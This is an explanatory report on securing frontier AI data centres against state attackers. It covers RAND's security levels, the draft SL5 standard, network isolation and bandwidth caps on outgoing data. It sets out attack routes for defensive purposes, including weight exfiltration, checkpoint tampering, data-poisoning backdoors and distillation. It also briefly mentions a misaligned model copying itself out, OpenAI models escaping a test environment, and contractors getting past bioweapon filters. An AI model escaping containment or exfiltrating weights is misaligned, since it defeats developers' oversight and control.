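# Building AI data centres that can resist state attackers: design requirements and public funding

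## What an AI data centre holds and who might attack it

An AI data centre is a site where a company trains or runs artificial intelligence models on large numbers of specialised chips. The most capable current models, called frontier models, are expensive. Closed models, which their developers keep private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That money pays for the model's weights, a set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable chips can run the model. Governments and developers therefore have reason to ask whether a leading state could steal or sabotage a frontier model where it is trained or run, and what would stop it. The answer depends partly on the site and partly on how badly the state wants the model.

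### From training data to a running model

AI data centres take much of their architecture from scientific supercomputers. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes AI data centres as purpose-built for training, inference (using a trained model to answer requests) and applications. A single model passes through nearly every part of such a site.

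Engineers first load the training data (text, images and code) into storage, the racks of disks and flash memory that the computing machines share. The data arrives over the site's external connections or on physical drives. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, repeats a rumour that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, needed more than ten terabytes of training data.

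The storage supplies data to the accelerators, chips such as GPUs that carry out the calculations of AI models. Each accelerator has its own fast memory and sits in a server beside an ordinary processor, the host, which loads its programs and passes it data. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, so a developer has to spread the work over thousands of accelerators. At every step, each accelerator calculates from its share of the data how the weights should change. The accelerators then pool their results over very short, fast connections within a rack and a high-speed network between racks. Pieces of the model cross these links throughout the run, so the links are worth tapping for an attacker who can get close enough.

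In a run of that size, chips and cables fail often, so the accelerators periodically save the current weights to storage as a checkpoint from which training can resume. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each occupies two terabytes, and a training checkpoint is usually several times larger because it also records running averages of recent changes to the weights. RAND says this size helps the defender, since copying terabytes unnoticed is harder than copying a document. But each checkpoint contains a complete model. One from the last days of a run may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished product, and a long run can leave many of them. RAND's list of attack routes includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data.

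After training, the developer refines the model, tests it and copies its weights into the memory of the accelerators that will serve users. Those accelerators may be in the same hall or on another continent. Requests and answers pass through an API, the interface that connects customers' programs to the model. A training cluster could in principle work for weeks with hardly any outside connection, but a commercial inference site needs one to serve customers. RAND considers five settings in which a model needs protection, and the same weights may be in several of them at once: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, the public API, and the premises of a separate organisation that runs the model itself.

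Other equipment does no AI work but can still affect every machine. Operators use a management network to switch servers on and off, monitor their condition and replace their low-level software. An intruder on that network could bypass many of the operating system's protections. Power and cooling equipment has its own control computers. It holds no weights, but the accelerators cannot run for long without power or cooling, and a machine's electricity use can reveal something about what it is processing.

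Attackers might also want the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, which are only partly held in the data centre. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) deals with these separately. Such improvements halved the computing needed to reach a fixed performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Researchers carry this knowledge in their heads and discuss it in messages and at conferences, so a well-built site can protect it much less than it can protect model weights.

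### Theft, tampering and stoppage

Theft of weights has had the most attention because running a model costs far less than training one. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a model (a token is about three quarters of a word). These figures are from 2024. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The owner cannot take back a stolen copy, and the thief can run it without the monitoring and usage limits that the developer places on customers.

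There is little public evidence that model weights have been stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Those copies seem to have leaked through people with legitimate access, so the two findings are compatible. The lack of public cases is not very reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

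An attacker can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models this way, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The requests went through APIs, cloud providers and resellers. RAND includes distillation in its list of attack routes, but physical security can't stop it if the attacker can pass for a customer.

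Tampering changes how a model behaves while its owner keeps using it. An attacker might add poisoned examples to the training data, alter the training code or edit a checkpoint. One possible aim is to create a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular phrase triggers different behaviour. Tampering could do more damage than theft because the owner still trusts the model.

Sabotage is cruder than theft. An attacker can cut the power, wreck the cooling or erase the checkpoints, and may not need to enter the building. A state that could not use a stolen model might still want to delay a rival's AI development.

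Security specialists call these harms losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and protecting against one can increase the risk of another. For example, keeping very few copies of the weights makes them harder to steal but easier to destroy. RAND's highest security level includes an explicit trade-off of this kind, barring staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in production.

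RAND's report covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and leaves integrity and availability to other work. Later work has widened the scope. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme against "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also lists the exploitation of hardware and firmware, though this is better understood as a means to any of the others. A claim that a site has reached "Level 5" is therefore incomplete unless its owner specifies which harms the site is protected against.

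### RAND's attackers and levels

The terminology of levels comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to reach the model weights, in nine categories. Some are everyday crimes, such as guessing passwords. Others are mainly used by states, such as placing an agent in a job at the company, picking up a computer's radio emissions, or taking the site by military force. RAND included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

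The experts then scored each route's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for five classes of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with only ordinary defences. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the state classes, so a company that prepares only for criminals could miss them. Each class has a matching security level (SL). RAND first assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route it blocks, then adjusted the lists with the experts.

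The levels are cumulative. The table gives the scale of each class, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint it, and one of the measures RAND expects at each level.

| Level | Attacker | Scale of the operation | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Staff log in with a second factor as well as a password |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and off personal devices |
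| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion | Stored weights sit on a completely isolated network |

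The 1,000 people in the last row have expertise years ahead of anything public, and they include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations as well as hackers. The $1 billion budget is for a single operation. The state also provides infrastructure and access built up over decades, legal cover, and the power to intercept communications. RAND therefore warns against judging a system by what it would cost to break into from scratch. An intelligence service that already knows of an undisclosed flaw in common software can exploit it again for very little money.

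The classes describe types of operation, and one country can mount several of them. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 operations a year of the SL4 type but only a handful of the SL5 type. Whether a data centre needs SL5 therefore depends on whether some state would put a frontier model among its few highest priorities. Outsiders can debate this but are poorly placed to measure it.

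RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The wording of the definitions reflects this uncertainty. A system at one of the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. RAND asks for eight independent layers of security at SL5, compared with two at SL3. Even with eight, strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so excellent software security would not help against a bribed technician.

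In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The leading companies still seem well short of it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a Financial Times report that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3.

### The draft standard for SL5

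RAND presents its lists as benchmarks and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project within the Institute for Security and Technology, has been trying since March 2025 to write a standard for the top level. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March 2026 as a "Preliminary Draft". It uses RAND's description of the SL5 attacker, including its numbers, but is meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability together. Besides the weights, it covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that an attacker could use for distillation.

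The draft has 43 controls, or individual security requirements, in ten families, from access control to supply chain risk. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what the operator must add or change. Most of the controls in existing high-security baselines are still necessary, so meeting only these 43 would not make a site SL5. The rules for the building are in a separate chapter because the catalogue has no direct equivalent for them. They draw on the US standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

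The Task Force wants AI developers to be able to work at SL5 by 2028/2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to, though it does not ask all of them to work at that level from then on. It is mainly thinking of a company close to automating AI research, whose model would be worth more for its work inside the company than for sales to customers. Thiergart and colleagues argue that other states would then have strong reasons to get hold of the model or to keep a rival from having it. This is the best argument for taking the billion-dollar attacker seriously. It also makes the target dates a concern, because the group says on its introductory page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that on the default path AI will probably reach that stage before anyone reaches SL5.

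The draft has no legal force. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but note that being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole text. The draft leaves some problems open, including whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government help. It also mentions the insider threat of a misaligned AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the site. Many of the defences against states would also help against this threat, but version 0.1 has no measures specific to it.

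### Security by design

Security by design means deciding the security requirements before choosing the site, building and hardware. A retrofit adds protection to an existing site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* takes the first approach in its plan for purpose-built SL5 sites that protect trained models. The design requires limited connectivity and fixed software from the start.

The main reason for working in this order is time. A company can tighten its password rules in a week, but a new building or chips with particular security features take years. Thiergart and colleagues argue that nobody can retrofit these at short notice once the need is urgent, so they devoted version 0.1 to the slow items. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also predicts that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years.

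Starting early also carries a risk, because the Task Force expects significant refinement of the draft requirements. A developer who builds to version 0.1 may find that the requirements change after the walls are built.

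## Why existing data centres may not be secure enough

The argument for building new sites rather than only upgrading old ones has three premises. First, present data centres fall short of SL5, the top level on RAND's scale. Second, some of the shortfalls cannot be fixed once a site is built. Third, waiting would leave fewer options, because most of the sites companies are building now would be unsuitable when the need became urgent. These premises need to be considered separately, because someone could accept that present sites are weak and still think upgrades would be enough.

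### Three studies of the gap

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, published a gap analysis of the standards that data centres most often follow, including NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. It applied them to a site with one owner and one tenant that only trains frontier models, to find where their assumptions about architecture, enforcement and visibility do not hold. Its main finding was that the standards were not written for AI training. Many of their controls still apply, and some remain foundational. But the standards do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data, and outside classified settings they rarely require enough protection against leaking emissions. Operators therefore have to treat an AI site as an ordinary data centre or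 improvise their own controls.

The analysis shows that certification under one of these schemes is little evidence that a data centre could resist a state attacker. It does not show how any particular site would fare, because a careful company can do more than a standard requires.

NIST's draft of July 2026 instead compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which it had already published a threat analysis and a set of controls. The draft divides the site into four zones (computing, storage, access and management) and describes the threats and possible remedies. One difference is that the access zone of an AI site often has to handle requests from the public and fetch documents from outside databases, so very valuable data can sit behind an access zone that handles more traffic than a supercomputer's. The remedies are mostly familiar: logging requests and answers, checking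 every user and machine even inside the perimeter, verifying low-level software at start-up, and requiring a person's approval for critical actions. NIST leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a separate project, so a site could adopt every remedy in the draft and still be a long way from SL5.

In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich conclude that the AI data centres now being built are "not on track to be secure against advanced nation-state threats". They drew on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They gave priority to weaknesses that are specific to AI hardware, that only a state could exploit, and that several vendors share responsibility for. This led them to focus on side channels, tampering with hardware before installation,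 and the covert removal of model weights. They say only that today's AI hardware is "likely" poorly defended against side channels, because the designs are secret and independent researchers struggle to study them.

The experts' view deserves some weight, but it is a general judgement that is not based on site inspections. A study designed to identify neglected problems will also tend to find them.

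IAPS's claim that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres is no longer quite right. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes a specification from the European standards body ETSI that bans remote access to the most powerful accounts and requires support for secure start-up. It covers the computing platform, from access control to resilience, but not the building around it. More standards and frameworks are on the way. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 Task Force's draft and a federal framework.

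### Traffic, management and checkpoints

Three of the weaknesses come from the way a training cluster works, and better discipline alone would not remove them.

Ordinary company networks have firewalls at the edge and between departments that inspect traffic and block anything suspicious. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators and never passes through a firewall. NIST describes bursts of this traffic across tens of thousands of accelerators, carried by remote direct memory access. This lets one machine write into another's memory without the operating systems handling the data, so security software on the host may not detect the transfer. FAI found that these networks lack the inspection points that existing standards expect. Adding them would slow the data exchange that training depends on.

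A rough calculation shows why the theft of model weights would be hard to spot in a training cluster's internal traffic. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each working copy sends out two bytes of corrections per weight at every step, or two terabytes per step. If a step takes ten seconds, one copy sends more than 17,000 terabytes a day. Moving the two-terabyte weights from one rack to another would add about a hundredth of one per cent to that day's traffic. Inspecting the content would not reveal the theft either, because weights and corrections are both long runs of numbers. The size of the weights is more useful for detecting theft where data leaves the cluster, because a cluster used only for training sends little data outside.

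The management network connects operators to a small separate processor in each server, the baseboard management controller, which works independently of the operating system and controls how the machine starts. Malicious code at this level can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a new disk. NIST reports that researchers have found controllers that leak passwords or allow full remote access. Because the controllers all connect to the same management system, an intruder who takes it over can repeat the attack on one server after another. FAI wants operators to give this network their highest level of protection. IAPS also lists it among the routes by which model weights could leave the data centre.

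Training creates many copies of a model because developers save checkpoints to recover from hardware failures. NIST reports that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly. A 60-day run with hourly checkpoints would write 1,440 of them. Engineers delete most of these, but only after each has crossed the storage network. An attacker could also alter a checkpoint, which the cluster would then load after the next serious failure. NIST describes a partial remedy in which the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of a step instead of reloading a checkpoint. This could make reloads less frequent, but developers would still want checkpoints in case of a larger failure.

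Responding to an intrusion is also expensive. A company that suspects a break-in on its office network can disconnect a few machines while it investigates, but a training run depends on the whole cluster working together, so isolating part of it may stop the entire run. FAI notes that the value of the lost computing time complicates the decision to intervene, and managers may be tempted to let a run continue despite signs of an intrusion.

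### Shared buildings

FAI assumed a site with a single tenant, but many data centres have several. In colocation, companies rent racks or halls in the same building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Sara Shah and Tal Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, point out that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same buildings. A rival's intelligence service could plant a listening device or replace a component without breaking in, by working through a tenant with a valid lease or one of the short-term contractors who regularly swap servers. According to Shah and Feldman, colocation makes up more than 90 per cent of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity.

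Most computing capacity is outside colocation buildings, and the largest training clusters tend to have a site to themselves. But a developer that serves customers around the world may keep copies of its weights in many places, and a thief needs to steal only one. Shah and Feldman think tampering is much easier abroad, away from American oversight. American law also does not keep rivals out of data centres in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that selling computing from an American data centre to a US company is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so the export control authorities have few tools to restrict it.

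Sharing a machine is riskier than sharing a building. Cloud operators sometimes divide a single accelerator among customers to keep it in use. If the operator does not clear the chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the leftover data. NIST also warns of attacks between tenants through power and heat. SecurityWeek reports a similar warning from the security company Lava Labs that systems designed for trusted operators now host unrelated customers. A frontier developer can avoid most of these risks by renting whole machines, but it would still share the building with other customers.

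### The level that companies have reached

The most specific public estimate comes from Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, she estimated that most frontier companies were at about the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought that a few of the most advanced were perhaps starting on SL4 and that some companies were much lower. She said that this was her own estimate and that it was not publicly stated anywhere. Mehta relays a Financial Times report whose assessments agree with hers, placing OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. This agreement would be stronger evidence if we knew that the assessors had different informants.

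The companies do not grade themselves on RAND's scale in their own 2026 statements. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and adds that the company cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, a level on its own scale that is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) aimed the security measures at non-state threats. Anthropic does refer to RAND's levels in its recommendations for the whole industry, but it names SL4, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

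The roadmap also contains the best evidence that at least one leading developer, Anthropic, had not reached SL5. RAND's definition requires stored weights to be kept on a completely isolated network. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under air-gapped conditions, with no connection to outside networks, mostly to find out how much these conditions would reduce productivity. It had given less attention to physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, and it added physical security at data centres to its goals for July 2027.

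Less public information is available about OpenAI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation of research workloads and fewer shared services after the company's own models got out of a test environment. The post does not discuss buildings or foreign intelligence services. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its frontier training ran without live internet access. This is an improvement, but a cluster without internet access can still be connected to other company networks.

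Some evidence suggests that security has gaps even at levels well below SL5. An outside commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights the admission that after-the-fact monitoring does not yet cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to reach Anthropic's models, including one of its most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which then contained it within 90 minutes. The case is weak evidence about weight theft, because nobody took weights and using a model is far easier than copying it, but it shows that people with modest resources could go unnoticed for weeks.

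One expert's estimate, a press report and companies' statements about themselves are weak evidence for placing a company at a particular level. The evidence may stay weak, since even a company with excellent defences would have reason to keep quiet about them. Anthropic, for example, redacts its public roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers. There is also no US federal agency responsible for analysing novel risks to data centres, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). But the first premise requires only that present sites fall short of SL5, whether they are at SL2 or SL4, and no developer has publicly claimed that its sites meet SL5.

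### What a repair would take

The second premise is the important one for anyone deciding whether to build. The shortfalls differ in what it takes to repair them.

| Repair | Shortfalls it could fix | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Software and procedure | Open outbound connections, too many accounts with access to weights, weakly protected checkpoints, a poorly guarded management network | Staff time and interrupted research |
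| Rebuilding one hall | Gaps in walls and ceiling, simple doors, missing shielding, unfiltered power lines | Emptying the hall, and the landlord's consent |
| A new site, structure or chip design | A bad location, close neighbours, a frame that cannot carry the enclosure, accelerators that lack the necessary security features | Years of construction or chip development |

Companies have shown they can make the software repairs within months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April 2026, when the company judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and made internal services verify each other before communicating. About 150 product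 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their targets by early summer.

These repairs are quick, but they delay research and require money and computing power. OpenAI reports that its own programme brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. In August, a significant number of workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to the new environments. Monitoring its models' behaviour alone uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used for the inference being monitored.

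Rebuilding a hall is slower and depends on the structure. Thiergart and colleagues want the protected area to be completely enclosed, with no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling, and shielding to be designed into the construction as far as practicable. A builder can add much of this to an existing room, provided the room is empty and the frame can carry the load.

Chip design belongs in the last row for a different reason than location does. A developer cannot add a missing security feature to an accelerator it has already bought, but operators replace accelerators every few years, so a hall can receive better chips once somebody makes them. However, a developer that waits can lose influence over the vendors' designs, and Thiergart and colleagues say it cannot gain that influence retroactively.

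### One leased hall

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer leases a hall with 4,000 accelerators in a colocation building, where three other companies rent halls on the same floor. The landlord's technicians run the power, cooling and fire suppression, and contractors replace failed servers.

The developer starts with the measures it controls. It blocks outbound traffic, removes unnecessary accounts, puts the management controllers on a separate network, encrypts the checkpoints and limits how many it keeps. This work requires little from the landlord and takes a few months. It makes the hall a much harder target for criminals and for states that rely on ordinary hacking, but adds almost no extra protection against a neighbour with an antenna or a contractor with an altered circuit board.

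The developer then has to move the accelerators out or switch them off while builders close gaps in the walls, fit interlocking doors, install shielding and filter the power lines. If the work takes three months and an hour on one accelerator is worth $2, the developer loses about $17 million of computing, on top of the cost of construction. The landlord may refuse to allow the work. The floor may not be strong enough, or the ceiling high enough, and the developer would probably learn this from a survey after signing the lease.

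Even if the rebuilding succeeds, the other tenants are still behind the wall, and the pipes and fire suppression still run through everyone's halls. Under the draft standard, anyone without the highest internal clearance needs a continuous escort inside, so the landlord's technicians could no longer come and go freely. The draft's list of *Open Questions* includes whether the enclave that holds the weights must be separated from everything else by rack, by room or by building, and how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression. If separation by rack is enough, this hall might qualify after expensive work. If the enclave needs a separate building, the developer would have to take over the whole building or leave.

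### The case for upgrading

A leased hall is hard to upgrade, but a developer that owns its whole site has fewer obstacles. It shares no walls with other tenants, can fence the land and put its own staff in charge of the cooling, and does not need a landlord's permission to rebuild. It may also be able to upgrade only part of the site, since in the design of Thiergart and colleagues only systems that work directly with the weights belong in the most isolated area. A developer concerned only with the theft of weights and keys may need to follow fewer building rules than one that also fears sabotage. US agencies and their contractors already convert rooms in existing buildings for classified work, although an office for analysts needs far less power and cooling than an AI hall.

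A partial upgrade is more practical for running a finished model than for training one. To run a finished model, an owner could rebuild one hall and leave the rest of the campus unchanged. Training is harder to confine, because every accelerator in the run holds part of the model and a frontier run may fill the campus. The protected area would then cover most of the site, and the owner would have to stop most of its computing during construction. The draft also requires physical protection for any system with network access to protected information, so the rooms where researchers work would need rebuilding too.

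IAPS says that designing security in from the start is simpler, more cost-effective and "sometimes necessary", and NIST says that it lowers the cost of later repairs. Both claims are plausible and fit general experience with buildings, but neither organisation's document supports them with figures. FAI's published findings do not include the cost of a retrofit either, and no public study appears to have compared the cost of bringing an existing AI data centre to SL5 with the cost of building a new one. Such a comparison would have to account for accelerators sitting idle during a retrofit and for the years before a new site can protect anything. Without it, it is reasonable to expect retrofitting to cost more, but how much more is unknown. The stronger claim that some shortfalls cannot be repaired does not depend on prices, but it holds only for sites with neighbours, a poor location or an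 unsuitable frame.

### Whether waiting closes options

A developer that waits can still build a secure site later, but it may not have one by the time it needs it. Suppose that the site takes L years from decision to operation, that the developer will need it T years from now, and that it waits w years before deciding. Building now is in time if T is at least L, and building later is in time only if T is at least L + w. Waiting therefore makes the site late when it would otherwise have been on time if T is at least L but less than L + w. If construction takes three years and the developer waits two, this happens when the need arrives between three and five years from now. If the need comes sooner, the site is late either way, but waiting leaves the models exposed for two more years. If it comes after five years, waiting does not reduce security and lets the developer build to a more mature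 standard.

Much therefore depends on T, and the companies themselves are uncertain about it. Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. On that timetable, a building started in late 2026 would not be ready when the dangerous period began, and upgrades to existing sites would be the only defence available in time. People who expect the fastest progress therefore have a strong reason to upgrade existing sites now, even if they also want new ones.

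In May 2026 Anthropic postponed its work on isolated networks by four and a half months, because it expected a larger safety benefit from a long list of ordinary improvements. A developer with limited security staff could reasonably do the same, and a construction project would compete for some of the same people. But property and construction teams can choose the land, check who the neighbours are and specify a stronger floor, and these steps cost little before the contracts are signed. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, likewise advises them to settle location, suppliers and access before they buy equipment.

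A data centre's location is the hardest choice to undo. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that investments abroad may turn into dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Replacing the software, accelerators or even walls at such a site would not move it out of range of similar attacks.

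## Isolating the network and limiting what can leave

Every connection to a data centre could let an attacker in or a model's weights out, but a model is useless if nobody can send it requests. The draft SL5 standard of Thiergart and colleagues handles this by cutting the whole development network off from the outside world, keeping the weights in a smaller isolated area within it, and restricting how fast data can leave that area. The speed restriction is the most unusual of these measures, and simple arithmetic shows where it works.

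### One network inside another

The outer layer is the SL5 Network, on which a developer builds, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. It is air-gapped and has no publicly accessible parts, so a developer could not sell access to a model running on it. The network can include offices and several data centres, provided each location follows the same physical rules and all links between them are encrypted.

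The weight enclaves inside this network are the only places where machines can read the weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) all happen there. A researcher on the outer network can send a question to a model in an enclave and receive the answer, but cannot open the files that hold its weights.

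Machines in an enclave run only programs on an approved list. The developer tests each program and then signs it cryptographically, so the machine can check that nobody has altered it since. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding in the enclaves, where a researcher types a command, looks at the result and types another. The outer network has looser rules. Code can run there without full human review, and research experiments that a model writes and runs itself are confined to environments with few privileges.

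This division places the strictest requirements on the code that could copy the weights. It will still slow down some research, especially interpretability and fine-tuning, because every change to a program must be tested and signed before anyone can see what it does. Even with signing, an attacker who controls the host computer might leak data by running approved operations in an unapproved order, and current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

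An air-gapped network still needs new training data and software. All outside data goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review some or all of what the tools quarantine. The operator records which version of the tools screened which data, so it can rescreen the data when the tools improve. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The air gap therefore does more to prevent theft than tampering, because an attacker who cannot reach the network can still publish a poisoned document that the developer may collect.

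### Two encryptors on every link

Where the SL5 Network connects two sites, its traffic crosses land that the developer does not control. At each end, the developer installs at least two encryptors in a row, made by different companies, so that an attacker who taps the cable and knows a flaw in one product still has to break the other's encryption. The US National Security Agency calls this arrangement the Rule of Two. Each encryptor must also meet Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment.

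The protection is limited by how independent the two products are. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different manufacturers, but two manufacturers could still buy the same chip or use the same software library. To get the full benefit, a developer would have to check the products' components as well as their manufacturers.

The draft's *Open Questions* include whether even several encryptors in series can secure a long-distance link against a state, and whether commercial equipment is sufficient or developers need the NSA-certified devices reserved for government and its contractors. Another is how to provide backups for encryptors that fail closed, meaning that they block all traffic when they break. Failing closed protects secrecy but can stop work at both sites. The draft also calls for physically protected cabling for any enclave traffic that leaves the shielded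 area, even if the traffic is already encrypted.

### What each barrier stops

An air gap, a data diode and a bandwidth limit stop different things, although people sometimes use "air gap" for any strong form of network separation. A data diode physically lets data pass in only one direction, for example through an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Whether it stops data from entering or leaving the network depends on which way it is installed.

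| Barrier | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Attacks and theft over outside networks | Drives and equipment that people carry across, insiders, leaking emissions |
| Data diode pointing in | Anything leaving through that link | Harmful data coming in |
| Data diode pointing out | Commands and malicious software coming in through that link | Weights leaving at the full speed of the link |
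| Bandwidth limit on outgoing data | Removal of something as large as the weights in a useful time | Small secrets going out, harmful data coming in |

Air-gapped networks can still be attacked, and Nevo lists digital access to them as an attack route. Somebody has to bring in data and replacement parts, and each delivery gives an attacker an opportunity. A data diode that only lets traffic in suits a site that collects data and rarely sends any out. Inference needs traffic in both directions, because requests go in and answers come out. An operator can use one diode for each direction as part of a larger arrangement, like RAND's design for an inference site, but the outgoing diode would still let the weights through. Only the bandwidth limit addresses theft through a channel that has to stay open.

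### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The design by Thiergart and colleagues uses hardware at the edge of each enclave to cap the rate of outgoing data. The cap takes advantage of the size of the weights, which IAPS points out are too large for anyone to memorise or pass on in conversation. It is meant to hold even if an intruder controls the enclave's computers and monitoring misses the intrusion. A software limit would be easier to install, but such an intruder might switch it off.

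If the weights occupy W bytes and the cap is R bits per second, removing them takes at least 8W/R seconds, because a byte has eight bits. For one terabyte:

| Outgoing limit | Time to remove one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

At one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, the defender has almost no time to discover the intrusion. At one megabit per second, the defender has about three months. At 100 kilobits per second, the model would probably be outdated by the time the thief finished copying it.

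These times apply only if the thief needs the whole file. A thief might first shrink the model by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which makes the model somewhat worse but reduces a terabyte to 250 gigabytes. The transfer would then take 23 days at a megabit per second and about seven and a half months at 100 kilobits. An operator should calculate the limit from the smallest copy worth stealing. The draft gives no number for this limit, and *Open Questions* lists the thresholds as undecided.

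The cap also has to apply to the whole enclave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attack in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server were limited to 100 kilobits per second but there were no overall limit, together they could send a gigabit per second, enough to leak a terabyte of weights in 2.2 hours. The cap must also cover every kind of exit, because slowing the main connection is of little use if the management network has a fast one.

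Even the strictest limit in the table is generous for people working inside the company. A token is one entry in the model's vocabulary, and 18 bits can identify any entry in a vocabulary of about 260,000. At 100 kilobits per second, an enclave can send out about 5,600 tokens a second. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through five or six tokens a second, so the connection could supply about 1,000 people reading continuously.

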